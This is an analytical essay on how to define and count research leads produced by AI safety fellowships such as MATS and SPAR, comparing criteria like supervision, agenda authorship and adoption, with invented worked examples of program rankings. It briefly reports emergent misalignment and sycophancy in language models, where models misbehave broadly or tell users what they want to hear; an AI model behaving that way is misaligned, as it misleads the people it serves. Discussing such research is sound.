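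| Company researcher whose juniors do only confidential work | Counts if the employer confirms it | Doesn't count |
| Research manager who has never been a mentor | Counts only by mistake | Doesn't count |

Requiring two projects is useful because a single success may be due more to luck or a strong junior researcher than to the supervisor. But the requirement excludes many people. Only 7 of the 23 mentors MATS listed for winter 2023–24 had mentored in an earlier MATS program. The other 16 would have needed a record elsewhere, and some presumably had one.

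The stricter rule can still include people without a senior post. In SPAR's spring 2026 list, Diogo Cruz, an independent researcher, and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri of the university MBZUAI proposed a test of how well AI agents understand their own situation. The proposal continued an earlier project they had run with other mentees. Assuming they designed both projects, they would qualify once both had led to published results.

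A short forum post could satisfy the requirement to publish, so an evaluator would need to set a minimum, such as a paper or a report detailed enough for others to check. The requirement is also unfair to some supervisors. One who realizes after six weeks that a project is pointless, and stops it, has shown good judgment but gets no credit. Supervisors of confidential work at AI companies are excluded too, which brings back some of the bias against companies that the supervision rule was supposed to fix.

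Requiring the supervisor to design the project is the most debatable part. At MATS, by its own description, advisors select mentors, mentors select scholars, and scholars "often select specific research projects". Scholars who choose their own projects get practice at what research leads do. The requirement therefore excludes some of the mentors who may be best at producing leads.

An evaluator could relax the condition and accept a supervisor who chose the general area and approved the plan. That would keep those mentors but also let in people who approve whatever a bright fellow suggests. The strict version is better for identifying research leads because it requires evidence that the supervisor can choose a problem. The relaxed version is better for estimating how many juniors the field can train, since a fellow can learn a lot from a mentor who didn't think of the project.

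### Directing AI agents

Both versions assume that junior researchers do the work. At AI companies, software agents now do much of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how the company's researchers use these agents. Among assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from an estimated 23% in March to 46% in October, although researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

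The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. By comparison, SPAR expects a whole project team to work between 5 and 100 hours a week. An hour of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to an hour of a student's work, but an OpenAI researcher clearly has a lot of work to direct, even without junior colleagues.

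Such a researcher might choose a problem, divide it into tasks, check the results and decide what to try next, as a research lead does with a team. The supervision rule would miss them, and it will miss more people like them if agents replace junior staff. The hiring managers and others whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected that within two to five years organizations would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people who can direct AI systems. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The number of supervisors could therefore fall while the number of leads rises.

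Counting AI agents as juniors would be a bad solution, because most of OpenAI's researchers would then pass as supervisors, including those carrying out a project that their manager chose. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of them had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) also found that over 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. Many of these users are presumably doing ordinary office or programming work rather than research.

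The number of agents someone runs is therefore weak evidence of whether they are a lead. Who chose the research problem is a more useful test. For now that is usually a person, at least at OpenAI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the company's view that humans are still central to AI development, and the researchers interviewed for the paper criticized the agents' research judgment. When asked about certain ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. But they said Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

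Companies can use the word "led" in confusing ways. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. According to The Rundown AI, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. By Rogers-Smith's definitions, that is mostly a contributor's work, and the lead is whoever decided that the task was worth doing.

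The stricter rule could cover these researchers if the evaluator dropped the word "junior" and counted anyone who had twice designed a project and directed it to a published result, whether people or agents did the work. This would be a reasonable test of whether someone can lead research, but it would no longer measure the shortage of supervisors, because directing agents doesn't give any newcomer a mentor. A funder who wants to know how many fellows the field can train should still count only those who supervise people.

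## Does writing or setting a research agenda make someone a lead?

Someone who sets a research agenda can choose problems for people they have never met, while a supervisor chooses them for a few junior researchers. If a hundred strangers spend years on questions one person posed, that person has surely led research, even without a grant, an organization or mentees.

Under the authorship criterion, a person counts as a lead if they wrote a text that sets out a research agenda. Under the adoption criterion, they count if people outside their team then chose to work on that agenda.

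Someone can easily meet the first criterion and barely meet the second. Steven Byrnes publishes yearly plans for research on how the human brain produces social instincts, and on whether AI could have something similar. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the research consultancy Arb Research, names only him under that agenda and estimates its workforce at one to five full-time researchers. The AI company Conjecture has an agenda called Cognitive Software, but Arb Research knew of no public output from it that year.

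A research direction can also spread without anyone writing an agenda for it. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave in many other ways, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes this as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work, and lists 17 outputs. The surprising experiment was enough to attract people to the topic. Free software can also attract people to a direction, and so can a mentor who suggests related problems to fellows year after year.

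One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey recognized that writing up an idea doesn't mean others will adopt it. This person had about ten project ideas and preferred those that would connect with other people's work, because they didn't want to "just produce the writeup, get some LW [LessWrong] upvotes" and see the result forgotten.

### Who wrote the agenda?

An agenda needs several connected questions, so the authorship criterion excludes most papers, which answer one question and mention a few others at the end.

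A text is easiest to judge when its author claims to lead the agenda. In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes next year's work on an agenda "which I lead at the Center on Long-Term Risk", a research nonprofit. The agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to how AI systems bargain that leave no side worse off. The post explains how the research might help and links to a fuller agenda from April 2026. An evaluator would only have to confirm with a colleague that DiGiovanni leads it.

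Papers with many authors are much harder to classify. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out unsolved questions about the inner workings of neural networks, and has more than two dozen authors from universities, companies and nonprofits. An evaluator could count all of them as leads, only the first and last authors (Lee Sharkey and Tom McGrath), or only the corresponding authors (Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai).

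Author order in machine learning follows loose conventions. On most experimental papers, the first author did the largest share of the work, and the last author is often the senior person who supervised it or secured the funding. The first author may be a research contributor carrying out the last author's idea, or the idea may be the first author's and the last author may have done little more than comment on drafts. Papers in mathematics and theoretical computer science often list authors alphabetically instead. A 2025 paper on AI debate by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving fits both conventions, so an outsider can't infer their roles from the order of their names.

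Author order means even less on forums. LessWrong first lists the account that published the post, which may belong to someone who only uploaded it. Many researchers also post under usernames. Arb Research lists some work under "johnswentworth" and some under "John Wentworth", so an evaluator who didn't match the two would count him twice.

Some agendas have no individual authors. Arb Research credits Anthropic's recommended research directions to the company's Alignment Science Team as a whole. Arb found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, only the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. Someone who sets the direction for a large team at OpenAI could fail the authorship criterion because the plan is an internal document.

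People who write a funder's list of research areas influence what the field works on, as grantmakers do, but the list doesn't show that they could lead the research themselves. Three people wrote the post that explained which technical directions Open Philanthropy wanted to fund in 2025. The post poses questions and gives reasons, as a research agenda does, and researchers had an incentive to read it because $40 million in funding was available. But much of the list describes directions that other people started.

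The best test is a contribution statement that identifies who proposed the questions as well as who wrote the text. If there isn't one, an evaluator could ask the first and last authors separately who did each and see whether their answers agree. First or last authorship is a reasonable fallback, but only for texts that actually set out an agenda.

### Contrastive Activation Addition

Nina Panickssery's prize-winning paper from MATS, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, is a good test of whether authorship shows which ideas came from a fellow and which from a mentor. The paper presents a way to change a language model's behavior without retraining it, including its sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

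The method starts with many pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the sycophantic answer and the other with the honest one. The researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the answer in each prompt. They then average the differences:

v = (1/N) × Σ [a(question, sycophantic answer) − a(question, honest answer)]

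Here N is the number of pairs and a is the list of activations at a chosen layer of the model. The result, v, is called a steering vector. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes makes the model more sycophantic, and subtracting one makes it less so.

Panickssery published her first post on the project, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, in July 2023 and named Evan Hubinger as her mentor. She built a vector from Anthropic's sycophancy questions and found that it also changed how truthfully a model answered questions about common misconceptions. She suggested this could be a promising direction for understanding dishonesty. Her follow-up, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, extended the work to a chat version of Llama 2. In it she again named Hubinger as her mentor, but thanked Alex Turner for "his feedback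 and ideas".

Turner and his colleagues had already shown that adding a fixed vector to a model's activations could steer the model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a later paper on sycophancy, credits them with demonstrating this and Panickssery's team with formalizing it through averages over labeled pairs. On the finished Llama 2 paper, Panickssery is first author, Hubinger is second to last and Turner is last. The first-or-last test would therefore count Panickssery, the fellow, and Turner, but not Hubinger, the official mentor.

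Neither Panickssery, the fellow, nor Hubinger, her mentor, came up with the broad direction of steering models through their activations. Panickssery probably deserves much of the credit for developing it into a method that works across many behaviors. It is unclear who first thought of applying it to sycophancy. Hubinger may have proposed the topic or just approved it. Panickssery wrote the first post in the first person, but people also do that with projects their mentors suggested.

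This is fairly good evidence that Panickssery could do more than carry out instructions, but it doesn't show that she set an agenda. The paper presents a method rather than a set of open questions, so it shouldn't count under the authorship criterion for anyone. Her later record as a mentor is better evidence that she is a lead. An evaluator who treated every influential first-author paper as agenda-defining would have counted her as a lead for work she did as a fellow.

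Later papers cite this one as "Rimsky et al." because Panickssery's surname was Rimsky when it came out. A program that searched for its alumni by their current names could miss one of its best-known papers.

### Testing for adoption

Adoption requires evidence from people who had no obligation to follow the originator. An evaluator could look for three things:

- teams elsewhere that state they are working on the agenda
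- funding calls that name it
- papers on it by people who have never co-authored with its originator

A workable rule might count an agenda's originator as a lead only if three separate groups say they are working on the agenda and have published something on it, and none of them includes the originator's past co-authors. Three is arbitrary, but if the rule required only one group, a single friendly colleague would be enough.

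Explicit statements are the strongest evidence because they show that a team knew of the agenda and chose it. But many researchers never mention whose agenda they follow, particularly once an idea is common knowledge. Funding calls are weaker evidence because they show only that a funder wants the work done, and researchers may drop the subject when the funding ends.

The co-authorship test is the easiest to automate, and it uses much the same data as van den Besselaar and Sandström's measures of independence. But it can credit an agenda's originator with work that came before the agenda. For example, Nathaniel Sauerberg and Caspar Oesterheld's paper on safe Pareto improvements appears in Arb Research's 2025 review, so it predates the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda. An evaluator who only searched for papers on the topic might wrongly count this paper as adoption of that agenda.

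Training programs' project lists could help show whether others have adopted an agenda. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp in 2026 and tagged each with research themes. Garg thinks of each project as a bet on a direction. If a mentor with no connection to an agenda's originator has a fellow spend three months on it, that is real adoption. However, a theme such as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, covers many agendas, so an evaluator would have to read the project descriptions as well as the tags.

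Citation counts are much easier to get, but they are a poor substitute. For example, *Playing Devil's Advocate* calls Contrastive Activation Addition the standard way to reduce sycophancy in its abstract, then tests an alternative, steering models toward doubtful or skeptical personas with vectors that other researchers had made for general role-playing. The alternative reduced sycophancy less but, unlike the standard method, didn't make the model less accurate when the user was right. This citation is good evidence that the method became a benchmark, but not that the later researchers took up Panickssery's questions, since they could have been pursuing their own.

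Other citations mean even less. Researchers also cite an agenda to criticize it, to fill out a list of related work, or to refer to their own earlier work. Suppose an agenda paper has 200 citations, of which 90 are passing mentions, 50 use its method for comparison, 30 are by the author's own team, 20 are criticisms, and only 10 are by outsiders working on its questions. A paper with 40 citations could easily have more outsiders working on its questions.

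Citation counts also favor papers over posts, and many AI safety agendas first appeared as posts. A sensible compromise is to use citation counts to choose which agendas to examine, then read a random sample of the citing passages. From 50 passages, an evaluator could roughly estimate how many citing passages were written by people who took up the agenda.

### Using the Shallow Review

Arb Research's annual review seems like a quick way to identify agenda leads, because it lists names alongside agendas. The 2025 edition covers about 70 agendas over the year to November 30, 2025. For most, it gives a short description, "some names", recent outputs and an estimated number of full-time researchers.

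The team gathered more than 3,000 links from paper archives, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and other lists. The links included all the papers of about 120 AI safety researchers. A language model filtered and sorted the links, then people went through them by hand. The finished review has around 800 links, including about 700 from this collection and others that the team added manually. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed the draft, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

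"Shallow" is a fair description, since the compilers weren't specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. A commenter complained that three papers listed for the company AE Studio had invented titles, though the links led to real work. The list now has the correct titles. Such errors matter little in an overview, but they matter more if a program's score depends on a handful of names.

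The biggest problem is that it's unclear what being named under an agenda means. "Lie and deception detectors" lists 17 people and one organization, and they can't all have set the agenda. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" list the same ten names, including the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. A name can mislead even when it's the only one listed. Jeremy Gillen is the only person named under "other corrigibility", a leftover category for work on AI systems that accept correction, but the outputs listed there include cryptography papers by other people.

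Arb Research warns in its *Methodology* that leaving someone out of the list is not strong evidence against their relevance. For example, Turner and Panickssery helped develop activation engineering, but neither is among the 12 names listed under it.

A person's place on the list can also depend on whether they point out an omission. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* initially left out Byrnes, who was in the 2023 review. After he pointed this out in a comment, the compilers added a section for his agenda. A count made on the day of publication would have missed him.

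A count of a program's alumni in the review would therefore show how many of them Arb Research noticed working publicly on technical safety, not how many set research agendas. It would also be very unfair to GovAI, because the review leaves out most policy and governance work.

The list of agendas is more useful than the names, because an evaluator could go through all 70 and ask who first posed the questions and who outside that group took them up. For some agendas, there would be no answer. Arb Research calls "iterative alignment", its term for repeatedly adjusting models according to their outputs, enormous and leaderless, though it estimates that more than 500 people work on it. Arb also says that the 2025 edition groups agendas more by type of solution, and less by charismatic individuals, than the 2024 edition did. This probably describes the field better, but it makes leads harder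 to find in the review.

### Timaeus and developmental interpretability

Timaeus is a nonprofit that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training, an approach called developmental interpretability. Researchers hope to detect a dangerous ability or goal as it develops and intervene early. Much of the work uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that connects what a model learns to the geometry of its possible solutions. A central quantity in the theory, the learning coefficient, roughly measures how complex a solution is.

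Jesse Hoogland, who attended MATS and co-founded Timaeus, is a strong candidate under both criteria. He wrote *SLT for AI Safety*, which argues for using singular learning theory (SLT) in safety research, and has promoted the idea in talks. His talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* kept the mathematics light and presented two ways to build on the theory: better understanding how models learn and generalize, and developing new tools for interpretability and alignment. Someone in the audience could take up either without working at Timaeus.

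The review's web page on *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* lists only Hoogland. The forum version of the same entry lists Timaeus and five people: Hoogland, George Wang, Daniel Murfet, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. An evaluator could count one lead or five, depending on which version they read.

The web page also lists 12 outputs, which allow a rough test of adoption.

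| Who wrote the output | Number of outputs |
|---|---|
| Hoogland, alone or with others | 3 |
| Murfet, without Hoogland | 2 |
| None of the five people named in the forum version | 7 |

Seven of the 12 outputs appear to be by outsiders, but Arb Research grouped the outputs by subject, so some of these outsiders may never have read anything by Timaeus. One of the seven, for example, is about how language models learn to reason, which many people study for reasons unrelated to Timaeus. Two titles are stronger evidence of Timaeus's influence. Ihor Kendiukhov wrote a review that uses the term "developmental interpretability", and Max Hennick and Matthias Dellago wrote a paper about learning coefficients. But these three may have worked with Hoogland or his colleagues before, and the learning coefficient is older than Timaeus.

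If an evaluator requires three outside groups, Hoogland qualifies under the generous reading and narrowly fails under the strict one. Reading the papers' introductions would probably settle the question. The estimate of 10 to 50 full-time researchers doesn't help much because it includes Timaeus's own staff.

The test should use co-authorship rather than employers, as Murfet's case shows. He and Hoogland regularly write together, and he helped create Hoogland's agenda. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists Murfet at the University of Melbourne and Hoogland at Timaeus, so if the test used employers, Murfet's papers would look like outside adoption of the agenda.

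In the 2024 alumni survey, Hoogland told MATS that something like the agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but that the program had sped it up by more than a year. If this is right, MATS deserves credit for speeding up the agenda but not for creating it. A count taken during that extra year would include one more agenda because of MATS, but a count taken a few years later might show no difference.

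A year could still be very valuable if powerful AI arrives soon. But nobody can observe when the agenda would have appeared without MATS, and Hoogland's estimate is one beneficiary's opinion. Another survey answer shows how rough such estimates can be. An alumnus who had organized two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment said that probably no version would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months. Perhaps the options applied to different conferences. MATS may have done more to spread this agenda than to create it.

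### Is this what "lead" really means?

Some people would say that only agenda-setters are real leads, and that everyone else is managing part of another person's plan. This view has some merit. Rogers-Smith put agenda-setting first, and the interviews MATS conducted in late 2025 suggest that training agenda-setters may be more valuable to the field than training more people to work on existing agendas. It is also hard for a training program to get an agenda adopted, because strangers have to decide that its questions are worth their time.

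Setting a research agenda is too narrow a definition of a lead. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* mentions leading a whole agenda as an expectation only for professors. A researcher might choose five excellent projects within Olah's agenda, recruit a team and discover something Olah never expected. That researcher would be doing work that employers say they can't find enough people to do. The same MATS interviews found that technical organizations mostly want people who can quickly run experiments on established agendas. Many of those people will be contributors, but someone still has to choose the experiments.

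Very few people would qualify. The whole field has about 70 agendas, some of them without a leader, so most programs would have few or no alumni who had set one. Suppose that two equally good programs have 100 alumni each, and that each person has a 1% chance of eventually setting an agenda that others adopt. The programs would still end up with different counts about 69% of the time, purely by chance, so a funder who ranked them by those counts would mostly be rewarding luck.

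Recognition is also slow, because after an originator writes an agenda, other people have to read it, finish their current work, start new projects and publish them. This can easily take two or three years, so a program's most recent cohorts would score close to zero however good they were. The authorship criterion is faster but easier to game, since a program could get every fellow to pass by asking them to post a research agenda at the end of the summer.

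Credit also tends to go to people who are already well known. When a famous researcher and a recent fellow pose similar questions, others will probably cite the famous one. Arb Research still names Paul Christiano under "extracting latent knowledge", the attempt to recover information that is stored in a model but missing from its answers. He helped start that work years earlier and deserves the credit, but newcomers who reshape an old agenda may struggle to get any. Turner was omitted despite being well known, which suggests that favoring famous people isn't the only source of error.

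Adoption doesn't show that an agenda is good, either. Sparse coding, which tries to break a model's activations into separate, understandable concepts, had 44 outputs in the 2025 review and funding from "everyone, roughly". The same review lists a report from a Google DeepMind team that got negative results on practical tasks and made this research a lower priority. The people who started sparse coding clearly led research, and that would still be true if everyone abandoned it. But a program shouldn't get extra credit just because its alumni started an agenda that became popular.

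The adoption criterion also fits badly with Kidd's argument for pursuing many agendas at once, because some of the most useful leads would then work where almost nobody else does. An alumnus who opened a neglected but promising line of research would fail the criterion until other people joined.

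## How do the counts and rankings of training programs change with the definition?

No public dataset seems to score several training programs on all five criteria. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* comes closest, but its table of nine fellowships only covers how many alumni attended other fellowships. An invented example can still show how much the choice of criterion can change the counts and rankings, because most of the effects are simple arithmetic.

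Suppose program A has 200 alumni, B has 60 and C has 20. All numbers for these three programs are invented. The table shows how many alumni meet each criterion, with the rate in parentheses.

| Criterion | A (200 alumni) | B (60 alumni) | C (20 alumni) | Order by rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a grant | 14 (7%) | 12 (20%) | 2 (10%) | B, C, A |
| Founding or heading | 20 (10%) | 3 (5%) | 4 (20%) | C, A, B |
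| Supervising | 50 (25%) | 9 (15%) | 4 (20%) | A, C, B |
| Adoption | 4 (2%) | 3 (5%) | 2 (10%) | C, B, A |
| Authorship | 8 (4%) | 6 (10%) | 1 (5%) | B, C, A |

Program A has the highest count under every definition because it is by far the largest. By rate, B comes first on grants and authorship, C on founding and adoption, and A on supervising, so each program could truthfully claim the highest rate of research leads by choosing a definition that favors it.

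These patterns could easily arise even if the programs trained people equally well. Program A might appoint many of its own alumni as mentors, B might send most of its alumni to universities, where they need grants, and C might admit people who already want to start organizations.

Rates can also mislead, because a program can raise its rate by admitting fewer people. Suppose C admits 20 more fellows and one of them founds an organization. C's count of founders and team heads rises from 4 to 5, but its rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, so C looks worse even though the field has gained a lead.

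### How far do two rankings agree?

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. To calculate it, take every possible pair of programs and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If there are no ties,

tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Programs A, B and C form three pairs. Ranking them by supervising gives A, C, B, and ranking them by authorship gives B, C, A. Every pair is in the opposite order, so tau is (0 − 3) ÷ 3 = −1. Ranking by founding gives C, A, B, which matches the authorship ranking only in putting C ahead of A, so tau for those two is (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −1/3.

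| | Grant | Founding or heading | Supervising | Adoption | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 1 | −1/3 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Founding or heading | −1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Supervising | −1 | 1/3 | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Adoption | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Authorship | 1 | −1/3 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The average rank correlation over the ten pairs of criteria is −0.07, so a funder who knows the ranking on one criterion can infer almost nothing about the ranking on another. If we rank the programs by count instead, the average is 0.73. Four of the criteria then give the order A, B, C, and the fifth, founding, swaps B and C. The count rankings agree mostly because they all reflect program size, so a funder who looked only at counts might underestimate how much the definition matters.

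Two criteria can have a high tau and still pick out different people. Grants and authorship rank the programs identically, but program B's 12 grant holders and 6 agenda authors could be 18 different people.

Tau is also a crude measure for so few programs. With three, it can take only four values, and two random orders would be exact opposites one time in six. It is more informative for longer lists. For example, *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, compared the rankings produced by two ways of averaging its scores. Tau was 0.906, so only about 5% of the pairs of countries changed order.

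### Combining the criteria

Since every criterion misses some leads, an evaluator might count anyone who meets at least one. An evaluator who worries more about false positives might require two, or all five. The totals in the example don't show how many people would qualify under any of these rules.

Between 50 and 96 of A's alumni meet at least one criterion. The total is 50 if everyone who meets any other criterion is also among the 50 supervisors, and 96, the sum of the five counts, if nobody meets more than one. Between 0 and 4 alumni meet all five, because only four meet the adoption criterion.

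| Program | At least one | At least two | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 to 96 (25–48%) | 0 to 46 (0–23%) | 0 to 4 (0–2%) |
| B | 12 to 33 (20–55%) | 0 to 16 (0–27%) | 0 to 3 (0–5%) |
| C | 4 to 13 (20–65%) | 0 to 6 (0–30%) | 0 or 1 (0–5%) |

Any of the three programs could come first under any of these rules, depending on how much the criteria overlap.

The overlap between the criteria is hard to guess. If they were statistically independent, about 82 of A's alumni would meet at least one. The actual number could be lower because founders of research organizations usually supervise people, or higher because people who head teams at AI companies rarely need grants.

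To count the alumni who meet any given combination of criteria, an evaluator needs a table with a yes or no for each person on each criterion. Clay shares the fellowship dataset only on request because it contains personal information. A program could instead publish how many of its alumni fall into each of the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no answers. Evaluators could then apply any combined rule without seeing names, although people might still recognize the only agenda author from a program as small as C.

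### Weighted scores

Another way to combine the criteria is to give each a weight and add up the weighted rates, as most university rankings do. This gives each program a single score, but which program ranks first can depend on the weights chosen.

| Weights | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each criterion | 9.6 | 11.0 | 13.0 | C |
| 40% for grants, 15% for each of the others | 9.0 | 13.3 | 12.3 | B |
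| 60% for supervising, 10% for each of the others | 17.3 | 13.0 | 16.5 | A |

A funder could defend any of these sets of weights. One who trusts outside grantmakers' judgment might prefer the second, and one who worries about the shortage of mentors might prefer the third.

University rankings can also change with the choice of weights. *How Reliable are University Rankings?* (Dasdan, Van Lare and Zivaljevic, 2020) ranked about 600 American universities and colleges on 11 attributes, such as graduation rates and the share of applicants rejected. The paper's own weights put the California Institute of Technology first and produced a top 20 much like those of well-known rankings. A computer search that took a few seconds then found reasonable-looking weights that put several other universities first, though it did not find them for every university.

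Even small changes can alter a ranking when scores are close. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) examined the news organization Tortoise's ranking of countries by AI development and found that slightly changing two of the weights made Canada and South Korea swap places.

Giving the criteria equal weights doesn't give them equal influence on the ranking. In the example, founding rates range from 5% to 20%, while authorship rates range only from 4% to 10%, so founding creates much larger differences between the programs' scores. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) proposes a way to measure the gap between an indicator's assigned weight and its actual influence.

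One way to test a combined score is to leave out one criterion at a time. With equal weights, the programs rank C, B, A, but B moves to first place if founding is left out and to last if grants are left out. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* ran this test on its ranking of countries. Removing its most influential indicator, the share of energy from low-carbon sources, moved countries by 34 places in total. The choice of weights and averaging method also affected the ranks of a few countries, particularly in the middle of the table.

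Dasdan and colleagues also tried the Kemeny rule, which has no explicit weights and chooses the order that disagrees least with the separate rankings. In the example, C ranks above A on four of the five criteria, C above B on three, and B above A on three, so the final order is C, B, A. The rule still counts each criterion equally, and two of the three comparisons would reverse if just one criterion ranked the pair the other way.

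A combined score therefore still requires choosing a definition. Publishing the five rates separately is more honest and lets readers apply their own weights.

### How much could be luck?

C ranks first on adoption because of two people. If one of them had gone into another field, C would have tied with B at 5%. A ranking should therefore include a measure of uncertainty, usually a 95% confidence interval. If an evaluator calculated such intervals for many programs, about 95% of the intervals would contain their program's underlying rate.

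The simplest formula for such an interval works badly for small groups. For C's 2 out of 20, it gives −3% to 23%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval is better:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of alumni, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For C, p is 0.1 and n is 20, so the interval runs from about 3% to 30%.

| Program | Adoption rate | 95% interval | Grant rate | 95% interval |
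|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1–5% | 7% | 4–11% |
| B | 5% | 2–14% | 20% | 12–32% |
| C | 10% | 3–30% | 10% | 3–30% |

These counts cover every alumnus, so they have no sampling error as a record of what the alumni have done so far. But a funder usually wants to know how good the program is at producing leads, or what its next cohort will do. For that purpose, 20 people are a small sample of what C could produce.

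The adoption intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking. Overlap doesn't prove that two rates are the same, so we also compare A and C directly. They have 220 alumni between them, 6 of whom meet the criterion. If those 6 were randomly selected from the 220, at least two would come from C about 9% of the time. This is weak evidence that C has a higher rate than A.

The evidence on grants is much stronger. Together, A and B have 26 grant holders among 260 alumni. If these 26 were a random selection of the alumni, B would have 12 or more of them only about 0.5% of the time. B's alumni seem more likely to win grants than A's, though this may just be because more of them work at universities.

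The intervals also treat each alumnus's success or failure as independent of the others'. Three alumni who found one organization together don't provide three independent pieces of evidence, so the true uncertainty about founding is larger than the formula gives. The intervals don't account for disagreement among evaluators about whether someone meets the criterion, either.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

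Statisticians can also put an interval around a program's rank. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that first compares every pair of programs, adjusting for the number of comparisons. A program's best possible rank is one plus the number of programs clearly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of programs minus the number clearly behind it.

No program is clearly ahead of any other on adoption, so each could rank first, second or third. On grants, B is clearly ahead of A, but C's rate is too uncertain to separate it from either. B therefore ranks first or second, A ranks second or third, and C could hold any of the three ranks.

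Rankings based on far more data can be nearly as imprecise. Chetverikov and colleagues applied the method to PISA, an international test of school students, and found that the UK's rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. A training program with 20 alumni is therefore very unlikely to get a precise rank.

*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) explains that similar methods can identify which institutions might be the best. When programs are ranked by grants, the best could be B or C. A funder could then investigate both rather than automatically giving the money to B.

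League tables help decide which schools or hospitals count as failing, but their use remains highly contentious. *Measuring success* (Foley and Goldstein, 2012) reviews their use in education and policing. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) warns that ignoring uncertainty can send resources to a hospital whose top rank is unstable. AI safety funders could make the same mistake by funding a fellowship that ranked highly because of one lucky cohort.

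One alternative to ranking programs is a control chart, which *Performance league tables*, an article about Britain's National Health Service, recommends for comparing units within a single system. The chart shows the average and the range that chance alone would usually produce, typically three standard deviations on either side of the average. Only results outside that range call for a special explanation.

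In the example, 10% of all alumni hold grants. The chart's upper limit for a program of B's size would be about 22%, so B's 20% would be within the limit. Using the chart is more cautious than comparing B directly with A because the chart sets a stricter standard and compares B with the average. It might suit successive cohorts of one fellowship better than separate programs with different aims.

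### Missing and shared alumni

A rate also depends on which alumni are in the denominator. *USEQIP* (2026), a study of an undergraduate summer school in quantum science, searched public profiles for everyone who had attended since 2009. It found information on 320 of 387 alumni, or about 83%. Of these, 77 had jobs in the quantum workforce, which is 20% of all alumni but 24% of those with information available.

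The range of possible figures can be much wider when fewer people are found. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 46% of alumni had responded. The true figure for all alumni would be about 36% if none of the others worked on alignment, and about 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but with response rates like this, a difference of a few points between two programs would be very weak evidence that their true figures differ.

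*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* relies on LinkedIn profiles that mention a fellowship, which Clay estimated cover a third to a half of all alumni. It includes 218 people from MATS, which claimed 446 alumni at the time. One commenter suggested that some of the missing people had left AI safety, while others had become senior enough to remove the fellowship from their profiles. If so, a count of research leads based on LinkedIn would leave out some of the leads.

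Several programs can also claim the same lead. In Clay's data, 21.5% of alumni had attended at least one other fellowship.

If someone attended several programs, the rule for choosing which one gets the credit can favor some programs. Among ERA's alumni, 20.2% did another fellowship afterwards and 9.5% had done one before. For MATS, the figures were 6.9% and 15.1%. Crediting a person's last fellowship would tend to help MATS, and crediting the first would tend to help ERA.

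Shared credit could also change the ranking of the invented programs. If two of C's four founders and team heads attended A first, and the evaluator credits only the first program, C's rate under the founding definition falls from 20% to 10%, which ties it with A. It would be better to report how many leads each program shares with others, since it is hard to tell which program made the difference.

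### Young programs

The rates also depend on how long ago a program's cohorts finished. Kidd has said that MATS's most important results, by which he meant new research organizations, leading roles at safety organizations and field-defining research, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the program. These results correspond closely to the definitions based on founding an organization, heading a team, and writing or setting an agenda. A program that finished its first cohort last month will therefore score close to zero on all of those definitions.

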